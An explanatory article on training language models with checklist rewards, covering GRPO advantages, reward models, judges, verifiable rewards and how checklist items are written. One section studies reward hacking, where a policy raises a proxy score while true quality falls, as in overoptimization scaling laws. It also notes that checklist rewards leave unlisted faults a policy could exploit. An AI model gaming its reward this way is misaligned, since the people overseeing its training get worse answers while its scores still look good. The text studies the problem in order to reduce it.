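# Checklist-based rewards for training language models: how yes/no items replace critiques, and what this does to reward variance and reward hacking

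## Background: how a reward trains a language model

A checklist-based reward is a way of grading a language model's answers during training. A grader works through a list of yes/no questions about each answer, a fixed rule combines the verdicts into one number, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that score higher. Apart from the grading, the process is the same for any reward, and it determines which properties of a reward affect training and which cancel out.

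Pretraining on a very large body of writing teaches a language model to predict text. The model can then continue a passage, but it has no particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of post-training is imitation of good examples, and much of the rest uses rewards.

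### From a reward to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, so drawing from it several times produces several different answers. A reward function then gives each answer a number. Nobody has to write down what the ideal answer would have been. The usual way to learn from such numbers is a policy-gradient method, which applies an update of this form:

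$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy produced, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive, makes it less likely if $A$ is negative, and has no effect if $A$ is zero.

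Raw rewards make a poor choice for $A$. If they run from 0 to 1, none of them is negative, so the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and the net effect depends heavily on which answers were sampled. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. Training then makes answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it.

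Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work of this kind, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 per question in that work) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

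$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer $i$ receives the same $A_i$, so the update carries no information about which sentence of a good answer led to its score.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

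| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

The update makes D much more likely and the other three less likely. B and C become less likely despite earning some reward, because the update depends only on how each reward compares with the others in the group.

Adding 10 to all four rewards also raises their mean by 10, so the advantages don't change. Multiplying all four by 5 scales both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by 5, so their ratio stays the same. A generous grader and a harsh one therefore produce the same update if, within each group, their scores differ only by an added constant or a positive factor.

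Whether rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged depends on the implementation. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling has almost no effect only while the standard deviation is much larger than that constant. The same paper notes that conventions for the standard deviation vary. In the example, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give advantages of −0.87, −0.29, −0.29 and +1.44, with the same signs and order. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards by 5 also multiplies the advantages by 5, much like raising the learning rate.

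If all four answers earn the same reward, whether high or low, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from their scores. Lambert reports that many developers avoid such groups by keeping only training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and that the algorithm DAPO discards all-right and all-wrong groups during training. A reward therefore has to produce some reward spread, which is the variation in reward among the policy's answers to one prompt.

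GRPO can learn from a very small spread in rewards, but this also makes it sensitive to grading errors. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, the same as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference came from a grader's error, dividing by the standard deviation gives that error as much weight as a one-point difference. Lambert describes the same property as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dr. GRPO removes the bias, but it also puts less weight on hard prompts where one answer in many succeeds, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

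Most recipes also limit how much the policy changes. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction. Many recipes also penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start of training. GRPO applies this penalty outside the reward, so it does not affect the advantages. Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty to let the policy explore further.

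### Where the reward comes from

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides the sources of reward into human feedback and automated feedback, which includes feedback from rules, software tools and other language models.

Human feedback came to prominence first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the comparisons become a reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 this way, and people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Since people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, and it usually learns under the Bradley–Terry model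 of preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so training constrains relative scores but not absolute ones, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A score of 3.2 from such a model has no meaning by itself. This is harmless for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant shared by all the scores in the group.

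Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual RLHF goal, high reward minus a KL penalty, and shows that the reward can be written in terms of the policy that would maximise this goal. The reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends on the policy alone. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the largest changes come from pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. People or any automatic scorer can choose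 the preferred answer, and Lambert notes that most popular datasets now rely on a strong model to do so. The pairs are usually fixed in advance and often come from other models, so the policy gets no feedback on its own answers as it changes. Online variants of DPO address this by sampling new answers.

A language model can also do the grading directly. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the answer or answers, and instructions on what to look for, and the model, called the judge, returns a score or picks the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. One of the paper's prompts, which Lambert reproduces, tells the judge to disregard three possible sources of bias: the order of the answers, their length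 and the names of the assistants. The agreement figure comes from ordinary chatbot answers, so it is weaker evidence about how well a judge grades answers from a policy that thousands of training updates have pushed towards whatever the judge overrates.

A program can check the answers to some tasks exactly. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. If a prompt asks for a Fibonacci function, the checker runs unit tests, small programs that call the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

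DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model from January 2025, shows why exact checkers appeal to developers. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned from only two rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes the DeepSeek team as saying that they avoided a neural reward model because the policy might learn to exploit it in large-scale training. The team did use learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last stage of R1's training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Exact checkers need a known answer or a precise specification, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they can't judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear.

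### Reward hacking

When a program can't settle whether an answer is good, the developer rewards something measurable that tends to accompany good answers. This measured quantity is the proxy, and what the developer wants is the target. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while the target stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

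Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns on the two scales. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

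A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, while the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower for the owner. A proxy can therefore sometimes safely omit something the owner values, but it takes a calculation to know when.

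The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, whereas a language model acts at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can act at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy is useless for training, as explained above. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and a proxy counts as hackable under it if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other.

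*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition and describes it as less strict than the one from 2022.

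The classic measurement of hacking over the course of optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade answers throughout would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies, and the researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy while keeping track of the gold score. The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

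$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size of reward model, so a larger one helps through a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak outwards. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, a result that they warned might depend on their settings.

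*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern when it fitted the formula to DPO and related algorithms, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not avoid the problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%.

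Random error in the reward explains part of the curve but probably not the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for high noise, in proportion to the variances. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy. With normally distributed or tightly bounded noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. For it to fall, either the noise must have a different distribution or errors must become more common as the policy moves towards answers that the grader misjudges. Policies trained on checklist rewards also move towards such answers.

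## Scores, critiques and checklists: the forms a reward can take

GRPO needs one number per answer, but a grader can produce more than that. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by whether they output a number $S$ (a scalar), a written comment $C$ on the answer (a critique), or both.

$$\mathcal{R} = \begin{cases} S & \text{scalar} \\ (S, C) & \text{semi-scalar} \\ C & \text{generative} \end{cases}$$

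A scalar reward model, such as one trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, outputs a number with no explanation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a student who wanted a neuroscience review with analogies and metaphors. Their scalar model scored two answers 0.4665 and 0.3209. The second answer was better according to the preference data, but the numbers don't show why the first scored higher.

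A semi-scalar model writes a critique and then outputs a number that depends on it. In CLoud, a 2024 design, an added layer computes the number. Other designs use the probability the model assigns to a chosen word, such as "Yes".

A generative model outputs only text, so the prompt asks for scores in a fixed format and a short program extracts them. On the neuroscience pair, the generative model DeepSeek-GRM listed four criteria, described the second answer's analogies as deeper and more creative, and gave scores of 8 and 9. This example was hand-picked, and the averages below are less favorable.

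Wu describes critiques as more expressive and easier to interpret than scalars, but notes that some learning algorithms can't use them without further processing. For GRPO, this means extracting the score, and the policy never receives the rest of the critique.

### How DeepSeek-GRM grades

Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM-27B on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model reads a prompt with one or more answers and first writes "principles", which are weighted criteria suited to that prompt. It then writes a critique of each answer and gives the answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

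Its training had two stages. The team first sampled critiques from existing models and fine-tuned on those whose scores ranked the right answer highest, leaving out questions that were too easy. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the model scored the best answer highest and −1 when it didn't. Nobody graded the principles or critiques directly, so GRPO shaped them only through the scores they led to.

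The principles raised the model's average score from 67.5% to 69.9% on several benchmarks that test whether a grader can pick the better answer. How much principles help depends on their quality. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o graded a set of hard chat questions with 76.1% accuracy without principles and 75.9% with its own principles. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct gradings.

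DeepSeek-GRM can also vote by grading the same answers several times, with some randomness and in shuffled order, and adding up the scores. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a sequence. Response 2 is correct, while Response 1 adds a stray term at odd positions.

| Sample | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
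| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 |

Sample 1 produced a tie because its critique wrongly listed a mistake in both functions, but the other two samples outvoted it. Adding scores also makes the reward more fine-grained, since three samples have 28 possible totals and one sample has only 10 possible scores. An optional second model, the meta reward model, rates the critiques so that the vote can exclude the worst ones. It rated sample 1 at −15.8 and the others at 1.3 and 1.7.

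A scalar model gains nothing from this, because it computes the same number every time and the average of eight identical numbers is that number. Semi-scalar models gain little, as the benchmark averages show:

| Grader | Form | One sample | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | Semi-scalar | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge, picking the better of two | Generative | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative | 67.9 | 70.6 |
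| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta reward model | Generative | – | 72.0 |

CLoud's critiques varied a lot from sample to sample, but its scores hardly changed. Presumably the score depends mostly on the answer and only slightly on the critique. The pairwise judge is limited in a different way, because each vote shows which answer won but not by how much.

With only one sample, though, DeepSeek-GRM did slightly worse than CLoud. On tasks with checkable answers, it scored 59.8%, against 66.7% for a scalar model of the same size, and eight votes raised its score only to 60.3%. Giving it the correct answer to compare against helped far more, raising its score to 91.6%.

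The weights that DeepSeek-GRM writes don't determine its scores, either. In sample 1 of the JavaScript example, it listed four weighted criteria, from correctness to output format. It then scored both functions under four other headings, such as usefulness and level of detail, and gave each function an overall 8, with no formula connecting the criteria to that score.

### What makes a reward a checklist

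A checklist reward supplies that formula. It has three parts. For a prompt $x$ there is a list of questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$, fixed before the grading of an answer begins. A judge or a program gives each answer $y$ a verdict on every question, which produces a vector of zeros and ones. An aggregation rule $g$ then turns the vector into the reward:

$$v_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ satisfies } q_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r(x, y) = g(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

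The simplest choice of $g$ is the share of items satisfied.

Because the list is fixed, all the answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same questions, and any difference in their rewards comes from the verdicts. A fixed list can still be based on sample answers, which some methods compare to write the items. DeepSeek-GRM instead writes new principles every time it grades, after reading the answers. It can therefore respond to an unexpected fault, but two samples of its grading may apply different standards. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, writing the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them, which would make the method much more like a checklist.

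The scalar, semi-scalar and generative scheme classifies a grader's output, while a checklist specifies its questions, so checklists don't all belong to one category. A judge that writes two sentences about each item and then "yes" or "no" is a generative reward model that runs once per item, and only the yes or no counts. If the reward uses the probability of "yes", the model is semi-scalar. If a program counts the bullet points in an answer, there is no reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) combined a judge with checking programs and found that the two together worked more consistently than either alone.

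*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, uses a classification that fits checklists better. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric checks only whether each condition holds. Checklists in the strict sense are atomic. The survey also requires the criteria to be independent of one another, an ideal that checklists don't always meet. For example, an answer written as one long paragraph fails both "Does it have three bullet points?" and "Is each bullet point one sentence?", so it loses two points for one formatting choice.

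A checklist differs from a constitution, a set of general principles that a developer applies across many prompts. A model may consult the whole constitution and pick the less harmful of two answers without giving a verdict on each principle or using a rule to combine verdicts. But a developer can turn a principle into checklist items. For a question about painkillers, a principle about avoiding harm might become "Does the answer state the maximum daily dose?"

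A yes/no checklist also differs from a 1-to-5 rating. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially when they rate narrow qualities. Two graders may agree that an answer is concise but disagree about whether it is very concise. The writer of a free critique has no fixed list of topics and decides what to comment on after reading the answer.

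A countable item gives partial credit and is a compact way of writing several binary items. For example, an answer that names two causes earns 0 on the binary item "names three causes of the First World War". If the item is countable, the answer earns $\min(c, 3)/3$, where $c$ is the number of causes named, so it scores 2/3. The cap stops an answer with ten causes from earning more than an answer with three. The countable score equals the average of three binary items: "names at least one cause", "names at least two" and "names at least three".

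Graded items are harder to break up. Changing "How well does the answer explain each cause, from 1 to 5?" to "Does the explanation deserve at least a 4?" makes it no easier to judge unless the developer also describes what a 4 contains. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they extracted yes/no criteria from people's written comments. In 13.8% of cases, the answer met the criterion only partially. They discarded those cases because "partially" could mean 10% or 90%. The low figure suggests that yes or no is enough for most criteria, but discarding those cases meant that their grader never trained on borderline ones.

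### RLBFF: yes or no to a stated principle

The same work from NVIDIA, published in September 2025, describes a form between a scalar reward model and a checklist. RLBFF stands for Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback. The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one stated principle, such as "clarity of guidance", and predicts whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

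RLBFF uses a yes/no question but gives a continuous reward based on the probability of "Yes". If the only possible replies are "Yes" and "No", a 60% probability of "Yes" gives a reward of 0.41, a 90% probability gives 2.20 and a 99% probability gives 4.60. A strict checklist would give all three answers a 1, so GRPO would get no training signal from comparing them. RLBFF's rewards rank the three answers, although the gap between 90% and 99% may reflect how easy an answer is to classify more than how good it is.

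The principles come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Feedback dataset, in which more than 7,000 annotators commented on model answers, with up to three comments per answer. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles from the comments, marked each as met, not met or partially met, and quoted the words that supported the label. Wang and colleagues then kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had raised a similar one, which cut about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority view agreed with the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases. These principles all began with something a person noticed in a real answer, whereas people who write ordinary checklists have to anticipate what might go wrong.

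The grader has two versions. One answers with a single token in less than a tenth of a second. The other writes out its reasoning first and takes more than ten seconds. The table compares them with a Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on preferences over the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a grader can recognise correct answers. PrincipleBench, which the team created, also tests for qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition.

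| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/no, immediate | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes/no, after reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Reasoning helped on correctness but hurt on the other qualities. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to whether an answer is right, even when the principle concerns something else.

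The researchers chose a principle to suit each category of test question, which helped the yes/no models in this comparison. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the immediate version fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. It still scored higher than Bradley–Terry on both, but lost most of its lead on JudgeBench. A good part of the benefit came from telling the grader what to look for, as a checklist also does.

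Grading answers one at a time also keeps their order from affecting the result. RewardAnything-8B, which compares answers side by side, scored 77.1 on JudgeBench when the better answer came first and 65.1 when it came second.

Wang and colleagues also used the reasoning version to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, with one principle per prompt. The policy never saw the principle. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. The yes/no grader reasoned before answering and the Bradley–Terry model did not, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the principles.

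### One prompt, four rewards

Suppose the prompt is "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word travel." The policy writes three bullet points: Paris is the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and millions of people travel there every year. The scores in the first three rows below are invented for illustration.

| Form | What the grader produces | Reward |
|---|---|---|
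| Scalar | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Semi-scalar | A critique that praises the facts and points out the forbidden word, then 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Generative | The same critique, ending in "Score: 6" | 6 |
| Checklist | Exactly three bullet points? Yes. Every bullet point about Paris? Yes. Avoids the word "travel"? No. | 2/3 |

The different scales don't affect GRPO, but a developer can learn more from some of these rewards than from others. The scalar model's 0.8 might include a penalty for "travel", and the only way to find out is to change the word and score the answer again. The generative model's critique mentions the word but doesn't show how many of the four missing points were deducted for it. With the checklist, the developer can see which item accounts for the missing third.

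Whoever writes the items also has to decide edge cases, such as whether "travellers" breaks the rule against the word "travel". A program that searches for the letters would fail an answer containing "travellers", while one that searches for the whole word would pass it. A judge might decide differently from one answer to the next.

If the last bullet point were changed to "Paris lies on the Rhine", the answer would still satisfy all three items and earn a full 1, although Paris lies on the Seine. A competent critic would probably notice the error and take off points, even without being asked to check geography. The developer can add the item "Is every factual statement correct?" to cover this mistake, but other faults that the list doesn't mention would still go unpenalized, including ones that a policy might learn to exploit.

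The checklist's extra detail also gets lost before it reaches the policy. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, but their average takes only four values, and GRPO applies the result to the whole answer. If the first Paris answer scores below its group's average, the harmless bullet point about the Eiffel Tower becomes less likely along with the one that contains "travel". Stanford AI Lab's post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues more generally that written feedback often carries far more information than a scalar reward. It describes a loop in which an evaluator writes structured feedback and an editor turns it into revisions.

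### Verdicts as feedback for revision

Checklist verdicts can also serve as written feedback. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own answer against a checklist for the prompt, then revise the answer using the verdicts, over several rounds. This worked better than free-form self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer without a list. Because the model graded itself, the improvement did not depend on a stronger judge. The same checklists are also used as a training reward, with a rule called DIVA that gives more weight to items on which the answers differ.

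*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a checklist would help. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities, with about ten yes/no items per problem. The 34 models tested had up to five turns to answer and revise. In one setting, the models had to find their own mistakes without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 percentage points, to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 got 0.1 points worse. In another setting, the models were told which items they had failed, and Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points, to 98.4%. Small models benefited less; Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7 points.

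Most of the checklist items behind the 98.4% came from reference answers, so a model told that it failed to mention a particular legal rule has learned part of the solution. GPT-4.1 then graded the revision with the same items. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better checklists are than free-form critiques. It does show that the large models of 2025 could fix almost any fault that was pointed out to them, but on these problems rarely found the faults on their own. A model that applies a checklist to its own answer, as in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, is between these two cases, because it is told what to check but must judge for itself whether the answer passes.

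Two other experiments offer similar but limited evidence. In *Writer-R1* (2026), six writing models revised their drafts using criteria from a small rubric-writing model, and their scores improved. The comparison included direct answering and holistic feedback from a language model. The writers' average number of revisions per request ranged from 0.68 to 2.45. *Autorubric* (2026) used criteria to improve the written instructions for a reviewing agent. Gemini 3 Flash graded the agent's reviews, and a model then rewrote the instructions once, using a list of the criteria that the reviews had failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 with Gemini 3 Flash as the rewriter and to 0.86 with GPT-5.4, close to the 0.82 for expert-curated instructions. Here too, the feedback and the final score came from the same rubric, and the experiment had no free-form critique for comparison.

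*RubricRefine* (2026) avoids both weaknesses. It covers agents that write code to call software tools, and compares checklist feedback with Self-Refine, which uses unstructured critique, by whether the agent completes its task. Before any code runs, the method uses the tools' documentation to check the code against a list of task-specific criteria. The checklist version beat Self-Refine with every model tested. It also beat feedback from running the code when the program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, because without an error the agent had no reason to try again. The advantage grew with the amount of data passing between tools and vanished on a benchmark where most tasks took a single step. When the documentation was wrong, the checks made the results worse.

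## Writing, checking and combining checklist items

Researchers were judging chatbot answers against separate rules before anyone trained a model on checklists. An early example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot introduced in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Its developers wrote the requirements for good dialogue as plain-language rules and asked human raters about each rule separately. They found that this gave more targeted judgments and trained a reward model to detect broken rules.

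Sparrow still depended on people, who annotated more than 14,000 conversations. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI gave most of this work to a language model in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Human raters had been filling gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters judging replies to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

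The OpenAI team wrote yes/no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's morals. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the team added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model. To set the weights, they generated four answers per prompt with a known ranking, from ideal to unacceptable, and fitted the weights so that the total rewards reproduced that ranking. They tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 human-labelled answers. In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content 100% of the time, but needless refusals only 84.7% of the time.

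These propositions applied to whole categories of request. TICK, a 2024 method from Jonathan Cook and colleagues, instead had a language model write a new yes/no checklist for each instruction. According to Chen and colleagues, human evaluators agreed with one another substantially more when they had these checklists. In 2025, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which turns such checklists into a training reward.

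### What makes a good item

RLCF defines an acceptable answer as one that gets a yes on every item. For this definition to work, the items must follow from the prompt and together cover most of what matters. They should also be objective, so that graders don't have to rely on taste, and atomic, so that each item concerns a single quality. Objective and atomic items are easier to grade correctly, and the RLCF paper cites evidence that wrongly rewarding a bad answer often does more damage in reinforcement learning than wrongly failing a good one.

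Suppose the prompt is "Write a polite email of at most 100 words asking my landlord to fix the broken boiler this week."

| Property | Good item | Bad item | Problem with the bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Does the email say that the boiler is broken? | Does the email describe the fault and give a deadline? | An email with no deadline gets no credit for describing the fault |
| Objective | Does the email have at most 100 words? | Is the email short enough? | Graders may draw the line in different places |
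| Entailed by the prompt | Does the email ask for the repair this week? | Does the email cite the tenant's legal rights? | The user didn't ask for this, and it could sound like a threat |
| Comprehensive, together with the other items | Is the email free of threats and accusations? | Does the email mention that the boiler doesn't work? | It repeats an item already on the list and leaves politeness unchecked |

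*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a grader should be able to check each item without outside knowledge. Only someone with medical training can answer "Does the response give a safe dose?" But any careful reader can check one of the paper's own items, whether the response recommends about 150 mEq (milliequivalents) of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Because the item supplies the medical knowledge, even a perfect grader will reward the wrong dose if the item's writer gets the dose wrong. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, also has item writers make each item a complete sentence so that graders don't need outside knowledge. The writers get several AI-written answers on which to test whether their items are clear.

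These properties can conflict. "Is the email free of threats and accusations?" is easier to check than "Is the email polite?", but a cold, abrupt email would pass the first check. Splitting a judgment into atomic items can also hide faults. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on tasks that call for complete answers. Judges with a detailed rubric did better when they graded the whole answer than when they graded item by item, and the separate checks made large omissions harder to notice.

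Even RLCF has one item that is not atomic. It asks both whether the response addresses the request without irrelevant material and whether its tone fits. The developers added this item to every list, with the maximum weight, because in early training runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

### Where the items come from

The easiest way to get a checklist is to show a language model the prompt and ask for one. The RLCF paper calls this the direct method and warns that the items may do little more than repeat the prompt.

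In the alternative, candidate-based method, four small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt, producing answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads these answers, writes a checklist of ways an answer could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The developers used this method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations.

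To compare the two methods, they reviewed checklists for 50 instructions by hand and had GPT-4o review checklists for 500. All figures are percentages.

| Quality | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
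| Follows from the prompt | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

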